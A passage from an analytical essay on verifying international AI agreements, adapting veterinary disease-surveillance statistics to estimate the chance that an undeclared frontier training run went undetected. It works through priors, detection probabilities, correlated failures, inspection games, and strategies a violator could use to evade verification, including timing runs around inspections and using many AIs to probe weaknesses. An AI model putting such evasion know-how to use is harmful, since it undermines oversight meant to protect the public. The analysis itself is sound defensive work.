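The verifier also has to receive the information and believe it. Intelligence agencies may hold it back to protect a source, and Western services watched Fordow for some time before their leaders spoke about it publicly. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) notes that the IAEA accepts information that states volunteer about one another and compares it with declarations and inspection results. The agency also runs a database that collects news, research papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and its analysts check the entries by hand.

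Krawec considers a similar public database for AI highly feasible, because researchers could build it without any government's permission. It could include leaks and shipping records for computing hardware. It would help reveal contradictions in what companies and governments declare, though a careful violator would try to leave little evidence to collect.

The sensitivity of this component is harder to estimate than that of the others. Engineers can test a classifier on disguised training, and analysts can test themselves by searching for sites whose locations they don't know. But a trial cannot reproduce the decision to risk prison by revealing a real secret, and intelligence agencies do not publish their success rates. The component also isn't independent of the others, because satellite analysts and inspectors often use tips to decide where to look. For illustration, reasonable guesses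 for its sensitivity are 50 percent for a company and 20 percent for a government, though the nuclear record could not rule out either 5 or 50 percent for a government.

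## How do the prior and the signals combine into one probability?

A regime searching for undeclared runs would have four sources of evidence, each stronger against some routes than others, and would need to combine them into one probability for the certificate. To do this, it must state how likely an undeclared run was before the search and calculate the chance that every source would miss it. It must also decide how to count clues that neither clear a territory nor prove a violation. If the certificate covers several years, the regime must also combine the evidence from each year. This step requires the largest change to the veterinary method, because a training run ends, unlike an infection, which usually persists.

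### Where a prior could come from

The prior could come from the record of nuclear cheating. Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria all hid nuclear work that their safeguards agreements required them to declare. They make up 3 percent of the roughly 190 countries under safeguards, but many of those countries have hardly any nuclear material. Assuming that only 30 had the means and a plausible motive, the rate rises to 17 percent. A yearly certificate needs a yearly rate, and five programs begun over 50 years among 30 countries come to about 0.3 percent per country per year. The same five cases therefore give rates from 0.3 to 17 percent, and none of these rates includes undiscovered programs.

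Nuclear experience is more useful for planning inspections than for setting a prior. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives an example with 2.5 billion usable chips and a violation that uses 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would need to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the violation. By the same analysis, nuclear inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year. The 90 percent is a sensitivity, the chance of detecting a violation if there is one, so it can't serve as the prior probability of a violation.

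The prior can also be estimated from incentives. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell: a party that wants to stay undetected won't cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, exceeds the gain. If the search has a 79 percent chance of success, the penalty must be more than about 1.3 times the gain. The prior then depends on how sensitive a possible violator believes the search to be, so a prior taken from the years before a treaty would be too high for a strict regime. But a government that expects a lasting advantage from a secret model may consider no penalty large enough, and outsiders can't observe how much it values the gain.

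It helps to separate the ability to carry out a hidden run from the decision to do so, because most of the available evidence concerns ability. Epoch AI believes smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. They expect that much of the rest could be traced too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Either figure is large enough for many design runs, but neither is evidence that anyone has carried one out. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a government controls enough hidden chips and, if it does, a 15 percent chance that it would use them for an undeclared run. The prior for that route is then 9 percent, and new evidence about smuggling should change only the 60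 percent.

The 15 percent has to come from someone's judgment. One structured way to make that judgment is the IDEA protocol, in which experts make private estimates, compare their reasons, and estimate again before an organizer averages the answers. This reduces the influence of whoever speaks first or loudest, but it can't make up for missing knowledge. *AI 2040*'s forecasters still disagreed about secret projects after working on the question together.

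When veterinary epidemiologists have no better estimate for the prior, they often use 0.5. The Swedish tapeworm study, *Combining information from surveys of several species*, started with that value, and so did *African Swine Fever Re-Emerging in Estonia*, "since no information was available." The meaning of 0.5 depends on the period it covers. A 50 percent chance of a run in each year implies a 97 percent chance of at least one in five years, while a 50 percent chance over the whole five years implies 13 percent a year.

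Territory raises the same difficulty. The Estonian study assumed a 10 percent chance that the virus would enter any one county. Treating the 15 counties as independent, it calculated a chance of at least 79 percent that the virus would enter the country. Similarly, if a regulator gave each of 20 companies a prior of 1 percent and treated them as independent, it would be assuming an 18 percent chance that at least one had hidden a run. Before adopting a prior, a regime should calculate what it implies for longer periods and larger territories, and check whether the result is plausible.

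### A worked example

All numbers in this example are assumed for illustration. If an undeclared run of 10^26 operations takes place, the chance is 40 percent that it uses a hidden site, 40 percent that it uses a declared site, and 20 percent that it uses many small sites. The table gives the chance that each component detects the run.

| Component | Hidden site | Hidden use of a declared site | Many small sites |
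|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| Power records and images | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| Monitoring inside data centers | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Informants | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| All components together | 85% | 86% | 54% |

The zeros mark routes that a component can't detect. A dispersed run needs more chips, but its operator could buy them in small lots, so the registry is slightly less likely to detect it than a run at a single hidden site. Informants are also less likely to expose it, assuming that workers at a small site need not know it is part of a larger run. Most of the other values lie between the estimates for a private company and those for a government. The 80 percent for internal monitoring is generous because it is close to the estimate for a company.

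For each route, the chances of a miss multiply:

hidden site = 1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6) = 0.85

declared site = 1 − (1 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.86

many small sites = 1 − (0.6 × 0.95 × 1 × 0.8) = 0.54

The system's sensitivity is the average of these three, weighted by the chance of each route:

(0.4 × 0.85) + (0.4 × 0.86) + (0.2 × 0.54) = 0.79.

The calculation should multiply the components' chances of a miss within each route before averaging over the routes. Averaging each component's sensitivity over the routes first gives 28 percent for the registry, 21 percent for power and images, and 32 percent each for internal monitoring and informants. Multiplying the four chances of a miss then gives a system sensitivity of 74 percent, which is wrong because it treats internal monitoring as a mediocre detector of every run, when it is good at detecting one kind and useless against the others.

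Here, averaging across routes first makes the system look weaker than it is, because each component detects routes that others miss. With only the registry and the power and image data, the same mistake makes the system look stronger. It gives a detection probability of 43 percent instead of the correct 39 percent, because both components are strongest against hidden sites and neither can detect misuse of a declared one. The tree therefore has to branch by route before it reaches the components. *Relative Contribution of Each Component of the French Ante-Mortem Surveillance System* does this for cattle tuberculosis, merging the separate trees for each component into one and then adding up the probabilities of all the paths that end in detection.

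The formula for an empty search turns the system's sensitivity of 79 percent into a probability that no run took place. The last column repeats the calculation with every sensitivity in the first table halved, which lowers the system's sensitivity to 48 percent.

| Prior probability of a run | No run, given nothing found | The same, with all sensitivities halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
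| 10% | 97.7% | 94.5% |
| 30% | 91.8% | 81.6% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 65.6% |
| 80% | 54.7% | 32.3% |

If the prior probability of an undeclared run is 1 percent, the quality of the search hardly affects the final probability. A government that then reported 99.5 percent confidence that no run had taken place would mostly be reporting its initial trust in the other side. With a 50 percent prior, halving the signals' sensitivities lowers that confidence by 17 percentage points.

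A search that finds nothing also changes where a remaining run is most likely to be. Runs spread across many small sites make up 20 percent of the undeclared runs assumed at the outset, but 44 percent of those the search would miss. Raising the detection rate for these dispersed runs from 54 to 85 percent would raise the system's overall sensitivity to 85 percent. The assumed share of runs taking each route is as hard to justify as the prior, and the shares would change if violators chose their route in response to the search.

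### Components that fail together

Multiplying the chances of a miss assumes that, within each route, the components fail independently. Veterinary studies often state this assumption explicitly, as *Evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of bovine brucellosis surveillance in a disease-free country* does. The assumption is doubtful for a hidden training run, because a well-organized project is likely to be good at hiding its purchases, its building and its purpose.

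Suppose half of all projects at hidden sites are careful and half are careless. The table gives sensitivities for each kind that average to the values in the worked example.

| Component | Careless project | Careful project | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Power records and images | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Informants | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that all three miss | 1.2% | 57.6% | 29.4% |

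If the components were independent, all three would miss a hidden site 15 percent of the time. With the two kinds of project, all three miss it 29 percent of the time, although no component is worse on average. The sensitivity for hidden sites therefore falls from 85 to 71 percent, and the whole system's sensitivity falls from 79 to 74 percent.

Components can also depend on each other directly, as when satellite analysts follow up an informant's tip. Suppose informants report 40 percent of hidden sites, and the analysts recognize 90 percent of those but only 23 percent of the others. The analysts still recognize 50 percent of hidden sites overall, but many of these are sites the regime already knew about. Images and informants together therefore miss 46 percent of hidden sites, instead of the 30 percent they would miss if they were independent. To avoid counting the same discovery twice,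 the regime should use the 23 percent when it calculates how much the images add.

Martin, Cameron and Greiner already included techniques for such cases in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, but the trees grow quickly. Three routes, two kinds of project and four components that each either detect or miss the run give 96 possible endings. *Alternative Methods for Computing the Sensitivity of Complex Surveillance Systems* (Hood, Barry and Martin, 2009) showed how to prune the branches that lead to identical outcomes. For example, neither the registry nor satellites can detect a run at a declared site, so that route doesn't need branches for their results. Removing each component from the routes where it can't detect a run reduces the 96 endings to 40.

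Hood and colleagues found Bayesian networks, which map how variables depend on one another, particularly useful for explaining the results. In a network for the hidden-site example, an arrow would run from "careful or careless" to each of the three components, and another from informants to images. Anyone who disputed the certificate could see which dependencies the regime had included and challenge a particular arrow. The network would still need numbers for these dependencies, and nobody has measured how often the components miss the same runs. Testing each component separately can't reveal that, so a regime would have to build mock hidden sites and have every component search for the same ones.

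Until it has done so, it can at least calculate a lower limit. In the worst case, the other components detect only runs that the best component for that route also detects. The sensitivities are then 50 percent for a hidden site, 80 percent for a declared site and 40 percent for many small sites, and the system's overall sensitivity is 60 percent. With a 10 percent prior, a clean search would still give a 95.7 percent probability that no run took place. If the individual sensitivities are right, overlap between the components cannot lower this probability any further.

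The same question arises when governments check each other separately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the treaty proposal with the 16-chip limit, predicts that the United States and China will run their own verification programs alongside the treaty body's, partly for redundancy. Two systems that each detect 79 percent of runs would together miss about 4 percent if their misses were independent. If both relied on the same commercial satellite images and chip records, the second would add much less.

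### Clues that are not proof

A year might end with alarms that investigators can't clear, such as a lost shipment or an unconfirmed rumor, and the formula for an empty search doesn't cover them. Andersson, Faverjon and colleagues (2014), in *Using Bayes' Rule to Define the Value of Evidence from Syndromic Surveillance*, adapted a method from forensic science for evidence of this kind. They divide the probability of seeing the evidence during an outbreak by the probability of seeing it when there is none. This likelihood ratio multiplies the odds:

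odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it.

A likelihood ratio above 1 makes an undeclared run more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. The clean search in the worked example has a ratio of 0.21, because a clean result occurs 21 percent of the time if there is a run and always if there is none. The 10 percent prior is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 0.21 lowers them to about 1 to 43.

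Andersson and colleagues tested the method on French reports of sick horses, adding simulated outbreaks of West Nile disease. In their spring scenario, the odds of an outbreak started at about 1 to 60, and five horses with neurological symptoms in one week raised them to roughly even. In winter, when mosquitoes seldom spread the virus, the odds started near 1 to 1,000, and five cases raised them only to about 1 to 50. Even a very high likelihood ratio can leave a hypothesis unlikely. In an example from *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, a ballistic match has a likelihood ratio of 10,000, but 100,000 guns were equally likely to have fired the shot before the comparison. The match raises the odds for the matching gun to only 1 to 10.

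The same observation can count for one hypothesis and against another. If a region normally reports about five sick horses a week, ten reports in one week are evidence for a small outbreak but against a large one, which should have produced many more.

A chip registry would face this problem if inspectors could not tell outdated records from diverted chips. In the earlier illustration, 935 checks of a registry with 10 million chips turn up about nine discrepancies if no chips have been diverted, and about 12 if 32,000 are missing. If the counts vary at random around those averages (a Poisson distribution), finding 15 discrepancies gives a likelihood ratio of 3.7 in favor of a diversion of that size over no diversion. But if 320,000 chips were missing, inspectors should have found about 39 discrepancies, so finding 15 gives a ratio of about 3,000 to 1 against the larger diversion.

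Finding nine discrepancies gives a ratio of 0.66 for the smaller diversion, which is weak evidence against it. If inspectors followed up all nine and found an innocent explanation for each, the ratio would be 0.05. Most of the value of these checks therefore comes from the follow-up. Andersson and colleagues also warn that a Poisson distribution underestimates how often very high and very low counts occur when cases cluster. Outdated records would probably cluster at badly run companies, so 15 discrepancies would be weaker evidence of a diversion than the calculated ratio of 3.7 implies.

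*Value of evidence from syndromic surveillance* extends the method to several streams of data and accounts for their timing. If one symptom usually appears before another, a peak in the later one without the earlier one counts against an outbreak. A peak in the earlier symptom alone does not, because the later one may still follow. Similarly, chips normally disappear from a registry before a hidden site starts drawing power, so an unexplained electrical load is less suspicious if a reliable registry has no missing chips. Missing chips remain suspicious even if no such load has appeared yet.

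Suppose that the clean search in the worked example left one large shipment that nobody could trace. If such a shipment turns up in 30 percent of years with a hidden run and 10 percent of years without one, its ratio is 3. With a 10 percent prior for a hidden run, the probability that no run took place falls from 97.7 to 93.5 percent. Three independent untraced shipments would reduce it to 62 percent. If one careless freight company had lost all three, they would count as little more than one.

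A year without any loose end is also evidence, with a ratio of 70 ÷ 90, or 0.78. If analysts recorded suspicious events but not their absence, their estimated probability of an undeclared run would drift upward.

### Ranges instead of single values

Nobody knows any of these sensitivities to the nearest 10 percent. Modelers usually draw such inputs from ranges instead of using single values, as the Swedish tapeworm study did. In *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) did this for wild poliovirus in Nigeria, where they could compare their result with what happened later.

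Nigeria looks for polio by having doctors report children with sudden paralysis and laboratories test wastewater. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, and someone must then notice the case, collect adequate stool samples in time, and detect the virus in the laboratory. Nightingale and colleagues gave each step a range of probabilities. They started with a 90 percent chance that the health system learns of a paralyzed child, with an interval from 60 to 99 percent, and adjusted it for how well each district had been reporting. They repeated the calculation every month for all 774 districts.

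After 23 months without a detection, counted from July 2014, the model gives an 85 percent probability that Nigeria was free of the virus, with a 95 percent interval from 77 to 90 percent. But the virus reappeared in the northeastern state of Borno in July 2016 and had evidently been circulating all along. The model gives 98 percent for August 2020, when officials certified that transmission had stopped. An earlier study by other researchers had estimated 84 percent using data to March 2015. It also put the chance of detecting a case by the end of 2015 above 99 percent if the virus was still circulating. It was still circulating, yet nobody detected a case in 2015.

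Nightingale and colleagues consider their results consistent with both outcomes. An event with a 15 percent chance sometimes happens, but two periods in one country can't show whether an 85 percent probability from this model can be trusted. They also treated the two kinds of surveillance as independent, but fighting with Boko Haram had kept health workers out of much of Borno, which could have weakened both at once. The interval from 77 to 90 percent covers uncertainty about the inputs, but not about whether the two kinds of surveillance were independent.

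In a certificate for a single year, replacing a fixed sensitivity with a range doesn't change the final probability, as long as the average stays the same and the prior doesn't depend on the sensitivity. If the system's sensitivity is equally likely to be 63 or 95 percent, the average is 79 percent and the chance of missing a run is 21 percent, the same as if the sensitivity were known to be 79 percent. The range matters when a regime uses the same uncertain figure repeatedly. The chance of missing a permanent violation five years in a row is 0.04 percent with the known sensitivity but 0.35 percent with the two equally likely values, because a search that is less sensitive than expected is probably less sensitive every year.

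### An infection persists and a run ends

Veterinary authorities use the yearly update to estimate what *Quantitative evaluation of complex surveillance systems for pest and disease detection* calls the "current probability of freedom." If surveillance misses an infection in 2027, the infected animals or their descendants are usually still there in 2028, so the authorities get another chance to find them. But a training run that ends undetected in 2027 may leave only a file. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

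The table applies both ways of counting to a sensitivity of 79 percent and a 10 percent risk each year. For the disease, the 10 percent is the introduction risk, and for training it is the chance that someone carries out a new undeclared run. The table assumes that every search finds nothing.

| Years of clean results | Country free of the disease now | No undeclared run in any year so far |
|---|---|---|
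| 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 89.2% |
| 10 | 97.1% | 79.6% |

The probability that the country is free of the disease levels off at 97 percent, but the probability that nobody has ever carried out an undeclared run keeps falling, because every year adds another chance that one went undetected. Surveillance still helps a great deal, since without it the five-year figure would be 59 percent. But to be 95 percent sure that no run took place in a decade, with the same 10 percent risk each year, the regime would need a sensitivity of about 95 percent every year.

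If officials applied the veterinary update to training runs without changing it, they could report a probability of 97 percent after ten years. This would be the probability that no violation was under way at the end of the decade, but readers might assume it covered all ten years. Governments are likely to care more about the whole period, because a model trained in the second year can still be in use in the tenth.

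Veterinary medicine has a similar problem. The prions that cause chronic wasting disease in deer can remain in the environment after infected animals have gone, so *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)* suggests accounting for that contamination in areas with past cases, as well as for the risk of a new introduction.

The falling column assumes that each year's risk is separate. The 10 percent could instead describe a single secret program that, if it exists, carries out a run every year. The regime would then have five chances to catch it, and if those chances were independent, five clean years would leave less than a 0.01 percent probability that the program existed. The prior probability of at least one run in the five years is 41 percent under the first assumption and 10 percent under the second. A real threat probably combines a lasting program with occasional new attempts,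 so a certificate covering several years should state how much of the risk it assigns to each.

### Hidden chips as a lasting state

The chips used for a run usually remain after it ends, so a regime can accumulate evidence about hidden chips in much the same way as evidence about an infection. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a regime that tracks every new chip needs to find hidden ones only when the agreement begins, because no more can be added later. The introduction risk for hidden chips would then be close to zero.

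Suppose there is initially a 30 percent chance that someone has hidden enough chips for a design run, and each year's search has a 40 percent chance of finding them. If no new chips leak, five years of searches that find nothing raise the probability that there is no such stockpile from 70 to 97 percent, and more such years raise it further. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone assembles a new stockpile, the probability levels off at 92 percent. This yearly risk can also vary, as it can in an online calculator for foot-and-mouth disease from Ausvet, an epidemiology consultancy. A regime could likewise assume a higher risk for a year in which a chip factory had shut inspectors out.

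This accumulation also requires each new search to have a real chance of finding what the previous one missed. Suppose the 40 percent is an average, and half of all stockpiles have an 80 percent chance of discovery each year while the other half are impossible to find with the methods in use. Clean results would soon rule out the first half, but the probability of no stockpile would never rise above 82 percent. In the earlier example of careful and careless projects, 98 percent of the hidden sites that escape one search belong to careful projects. A second search with the same methods would therefore have only a 44 percent chance of finding a site the first had missed, compared with 71 percent for the first.

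Later searches can strengthen a certificate for an earlier year. In the worked example, suppose that the chips from any hidden or dispersed run in 2027 stay in place through 2028, and that the second search is independent of the first. The second search then raises the combined sensitivity to a run in 2027 from 79 to 89 percent. If both searches find nothing, the probability that no run took place in 2027 rises from 97.7 to 98.8 percent, given a 10 percent prior probability of a run.

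None of that gain comes from the declared-site route, where inspectors would depend on tamper-proof records from 2027. If the operator must keep these records, inspectors can check more samples years later, perhaps with better methods. If it may delete them at the end of the year, the sensitivity for that route stays at 86 percent unless an informant comes forward later.

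## What changes when someone is trying not to be found?

Someone hiding a training run would study the search and plan around it, whereas a tapeworm spreads among foxes the same way regardless of where veterinarians look. A sensitivity that is accurate for accidental violations may therefore be far too high for deliberate ones. Koopmanschap and Barten say that active concealment is under-investigated and that their own conclusions about it are highly uncertain. Much of the veterinary method still works against a capable opponent, but some of its averages must be replaced with worst-case values.

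### Choosing the weakest route

In the worked example, 40 percent of undeclared runs used a hidden site, 40 percent a declared site and 20 percent many small sites, which gave the search an overall sensitivity of 79 percent. Those shares would make sense if chance decided the route. A violator who knew the system would always choose many small sites, where the components together detect only 54.4 percent of runs. Each component works as well as before, but with a 10 percent prior, a clean search now gives a 95.2 percent probability that no run took place, instead of 97.7 percent. The probability that a run escaped detection roughly doubles, from 2.3 to 4.8 percent.

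Mathematicians study such problems as inspection games. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the US arms control agency commissioned the first serious work on them in the early 1960s. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) presents the subject as an extension of statistical testing to cases where inspectors have limited resources and must use them strategically. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) contrasts it with quality control, where faults occur by accident and there is no adversary. Most disease surveillance has no adversary either.

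The simplest inspection game has two sites and one inspection. If the violator knows that the inspector will visit site A, they do the training run at site B and the chance of detection is zero. If the inspector tosses a coin, the chance is one-half at either site, even if the violator knows about the coin. No other plan does better, because if the inspector visits A with probability p, the violator picks the site less likely to be inspected. The chance of detection is then the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest when p is one-half.

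Violators can also exploit the timing of inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies violators who can count the inspector's visits. Suppose inspectors may make three visits a year, each in a different, randomly chosen month. A violator who waits for the third visit has a 38 percent chance of finding at least three months left in the year, enough for a 90-day run, and risks nothing by waiting. If the inspectors instead decided each month separately, with a one-in-four chance of a visit, no month would be safe, and a 90-day run would face a 58 percent chance of at least one visit.

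When some places are harder to search than others, a regime has to visit them more often. Suppose an inspection recognizes a hidden run 90 percent of the time at site A but only 45 percent of the time at site B. If the violator were equally likely to use either site, the best plan would be to send every inspection to A, for an average sensitivity of 45 percent. Against an informed violator, that plan has a sensitivity of zero. The inspector does best by making the two sites equally risky:

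p × 0.90 = (1 − p) × 0.45, so p = 1/3.

The inspector visits B twice as often as A, and the chance of detection is 30 percent at both. The inspector accepts a lower average chance of detection to guarantee a minimum. The same argument applies to any number of routes. If detection is less likely on one route than on the others, shifting effort to it from another route raises the minimum. This works until the chances are equal or more effort no longer improves detection on the weakest route.

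Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals pay more attention to controlling known facilities than to finding hidden ones. The two researchers expect enforcement to fail first at finding hidden facilities, but they don't conclude that research should concentrate there, because progress may be harder. Better control of new chips would also help. In the worked example, raising the registry's sensitivity to dispersed runs from 40 to 65 percent would raise the whole system's sensitivity to them from 54 to 73 percent. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers could also cover two routes at once by checking for undeclared clusters and false usage reports together.

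A violator may pass over the least-watched route, because evasion takes time and computing power. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put more effort where violators gain more from cheating, and that violations will concentrate there too. In Rahman's simulation, a run of 10^26 operations spread over 4,706 sites is only as good as a single-site run of 2.1 × 10^25. Suppose the violator's gain is proportional to that adjusted size and getting caught brings no penalty beyond the failed run. The dispersed run has a 0.456 chance of escaping detection, so its expected value is 0.456 × 0.21, or about 10 percent of a full run, compared with 15 percent for a hidden site. This violator would choose the hidden site, where the system detects 85 percent of runs. But the assumption about value is crude, and outsiders can't know what a violator wants. Inspectors can rely on a 54 percent chance of detection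 whichever of the three routes is used, and on 85 percent only if they have guessed the violator's preferences correctly.

Nuclear researchers have added game theory to the analysis of paths to a bomb. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* (Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that maps a state's nuclear capabilities, ranks its plausible paths, and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither the state nor the inspectors would gain by changing strategy alone. *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2016) measures how good the verification is by the inspectors' expected payoff at that equilibrium. The 2015 paper tested its method on a hypothetical state. Applying it to a real one would require numerical estimates of what the government would gain from each path,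 a kind of judgment the IAEA avoids.

### Defeating every component at once

The worked example assumes that components fail independently. Careful projects already weaken that assumption, and a violator who attacks the verification system itself can weaken it further. One compromised official who knows the inspection schedule and receives the alarms might make several components useless.

Suppose that in 10 percent of undeclared runs the violator has defeated every component together. The sensitivity is then

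0.9 × sensitivity when the system is intact.

In the worked example, a 10 percent chance that the whole system is compromised lowers the probability of detecting a run from 79 to 71 percent. Adding components can't raise it above 90 percent. With a 50 percent prior that a run took place, even an otherwise perfect search that found nothing would leave a 9 percent chance that one had. More years of clean results wouldn't lower that figure if a compromised system stayed compromised.

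Veterinary inspectors faced deliberate evasion more than a century ago. Massachusetts required cattle from other states to pass a tuberculin test, which detects tuberculosis, and it accepted certificates from veterinarians near the sellers. Peters, who chaired the state's cattle commission, reported in *Obstacles to Enforcing Regulations Requiring the Tuberculin Test in Inter-State Cattle Traffic* (1900) that dealers had tried to corrupt these veterinarians and get certificates for untested cows. Peters thought the testing had probably been honest for only a few months. Each certificate looked like separate evidence about one cow, but a single bribe could make all of a veterinarian's certificates worthless. The state's numbered ear tags tied each certificate to a cow but couldn't show that the cow had been tested.

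A regime can make such a defeat less likely by giving its components separate staff, equipment and chains of command. Halving the 10 percent chance of a common defeat would raise the worked example's sensitivity from 71 to 75 percent. So would adding an independent component that detected a fifth of runs on every route, with the 10 percent chance unchanged. Separating the components may well be cheaper, but its effect is harder to demonstrate because nobody can count the betrayals it prevented.

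AI itself may make it more likely that a violator defeats several detection methods at once. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Davidson, 2026) examines the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement. Detection that took several days could be too slow, because a runaway speed-up in AI development might be over by then. Davidson considers reliable detection very difficult in an adversarial setting, especially if violators can use millions of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses. A workforce of that size could closely study every component of the verification system, when a human team might have time for only one. Davidson proposes guardrails that would stop AIs worldwide from doing this work, but concedes that this is tricky because people who want to strengthen verification also need to study its weaknesses. The guardrails would also have to hold on models that the violating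 government controls, where they would be easiest to remove.

Verifiers could also use capable AI, to read satellite images or to find flaws before a violator does. Allison and Herzog think that either side could benefit greatly in the nuclear contest between hiding and finding, and that the range of plausible outcomes widens the further ahead one looks. A sensitivity measured one year may therefore not hold the next, even if the regime stays the same.

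### Measuring a search that has never caught anyone

Veterinary laboratories can check how well a test works by adding parasite eggs to clean samples and counting how many it finds. A verification regime has no real violators to test on, so it would have to hire people to try to evade its search. Their attempts would show only how well the search handles the methods they thought of, and it could miss others. In the classifier tests inside data centers, for example, detection fell below half for one unfamiliar kind of disguise.

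A regime can at least account separately for the evasion methods it has tested and those it hasn't. Suppose it catches 95 percent of mock runs, and its inspectors estimate a 20 percent chance that a real violator would use a method no mock team has tried. Its sensitivity is then at least 0.80 × 0.95, or 76 percent. It would be 96 percent if the search always caught the new method, but the inspectors have no evidence for that. The 20 percent is also unstable, because a violator who learns which methods the mock teams have tried will look for others.

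Catching every mock team doesn't prove that the regime would catch a real evader. If ten teams try to hide a run and the regime catches all ten, a similar team could still have as much as a 26 percent chance of succeeding, at the 95 percent confidence level. A government with years to prepare may also be better at hiding a run than any team the regime can hire. The tests are more conclusive when the regime does badly, because a search that catches only 40 percent of mock teams is unlikely to do better against a more capable government.

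Epidemiologists can estimate how many cases of a disease go unreported, but only by starting from reported ones. France requires farmers to report abortions in cattle, which can be a sign of brucellosis, a bacterial disease. *Assessing the Mandatory Bovine Abortion Notification System in France* puts the system's sensitivity at between 30 and 40.5 percent, depending on the season. The estimate comes from a capture-recapture method, which uses the numbers of farmers who reported once, twice or more often to estimate how many had abortions to report but never did. A regime that has never found an undeclared training run has no such numbers. Even if it had found a few, the method couldn't count violators who had no chance of being found.

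### Farmers who hide sick animals

Disease surveillance differs less from the search for undeclared training runs than it may seem, because farmers also conceal things. *A stochastic simulation model of African swine fever transmission* describes why pig farmers in Vietnam tend to hide suspected cases or delay reporting them. They fear losing all their pigs, worry about their reputation, and may wait months or years for compensation that is low. Earlier research cited in *Evidence for the presence of African swine fever virus* found that up to 20 percent of farmers in northern Uganda reported selling all their pigs at the start of an outbreak, often secretly and at night. In Tanzania, *African Swine Fever Perception, Risk Factors, and Socioeconomic Disparities* found that people had secretly moved pigs out of quarantined areas to trade them.

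Epidemiologists usually represent a farmer's willingness to report disease with a fixed probability. For foot-and-mouth disease in North African cattle, *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance* uses a 95 percent chance that a sick animal shows signs, a 95 percent chance that the farmer notices, and a 70 percent chance that the farmer calls a veterinarian. Multiplying the three gives a 63 percent chance that a sick animal is reported. The three estimates came from the general impressions of veterinarians at a workshop. The 70 percent depends on the farmer's incentives, and would probably rise if governments paid compensation promptly and fall if they culled whole herds without paying.

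Disease surveillance can tolerably assume a fixed probability of detection, because a farmer who hides an infection rarely makes it disappear. *Small-scale pig farmers' behavior, silent release of African swine fever virus* finds that emergency sales by small farms are very likely to release infected pigs into the wider trade. These sales spread the virus, which gives inspectors more places to find it. A hidden training run doesn't cause further runs that might reveal it. Farmers selling sick pigs have also seldom read the government's surveillance model, whereas a state planning a secret run would have people assigned to study it.

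### When the estimate changes the behavior

Violators who respond to the search also affect the prior. Risk analysts argued about a similar problem after the September 11 attacks. Ezell and colleagues defended calculating terrorism risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times its consequences. They saw no fundamental difference between estimating these probabilities for terrorists and for natural hazards. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, objected that attackers may react to the estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker might avoid the top two because the government will have prepared for them, avoid the bottom two because they would probably fail, and choose the third. Another attacker might trust the experts and choose the top one, so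 the ranking's accuracy depends on how the attacker responds to it.

Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may know other things the defender doesn't. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has a 60 percent chance, but the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work and will switch to A if it wouldn't. A simple analysis would spend the whole defense budget against B, which saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget between the two saves 576,000.

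Ezell answered that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have. Brown and Cox recommend using a set of possible probabilities and choosing the action whose worst result is least bad.

Brown and Cox make the stronger case, and it weighs most against the assumed shares of 40, 40 and 20 percent for the three routes. But a government deciding whether to trust a treaty partner still has to act on some belief about that partner, and it can use a range of priors. If the prior is between 1 and 30 percent, and the violator may choose any route, a clean search in the worked example gives a probability between 84 and 99.9 percent that no run took place. That range is uncomfortably wide, mostly because the prior is so uncertain.

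### How much detection deters

The search can also lower the prior by making a violation a bad bet. Let G be what the violator gains from an undetected run, L what it loses if caught, and s the sensitivity. If detection comes in time to stop the run, a violation doesn't pay as long as

s × L > (1 − s) × G, or s > G ÷ (G + L).

Avenhaus derives the same condition in terms of the chance of missing a violation. If detection comes only after training has finished and the violator keeps the model, it has the gain whether or not it is caught, so the condition becomes s × L > G, which is the cryptographers' rule mentioned earlier.

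| Sensitivity | Loss needed to deter if detection stops the run | Loss needed if the violator keeps the model |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 0.3 times the gain | 1.3 times the gain |
| 54.4% | 0.8 times the gain | 1.8 times the gain |
| 30% | 2.3 times the gain | 3.3 times the gain |

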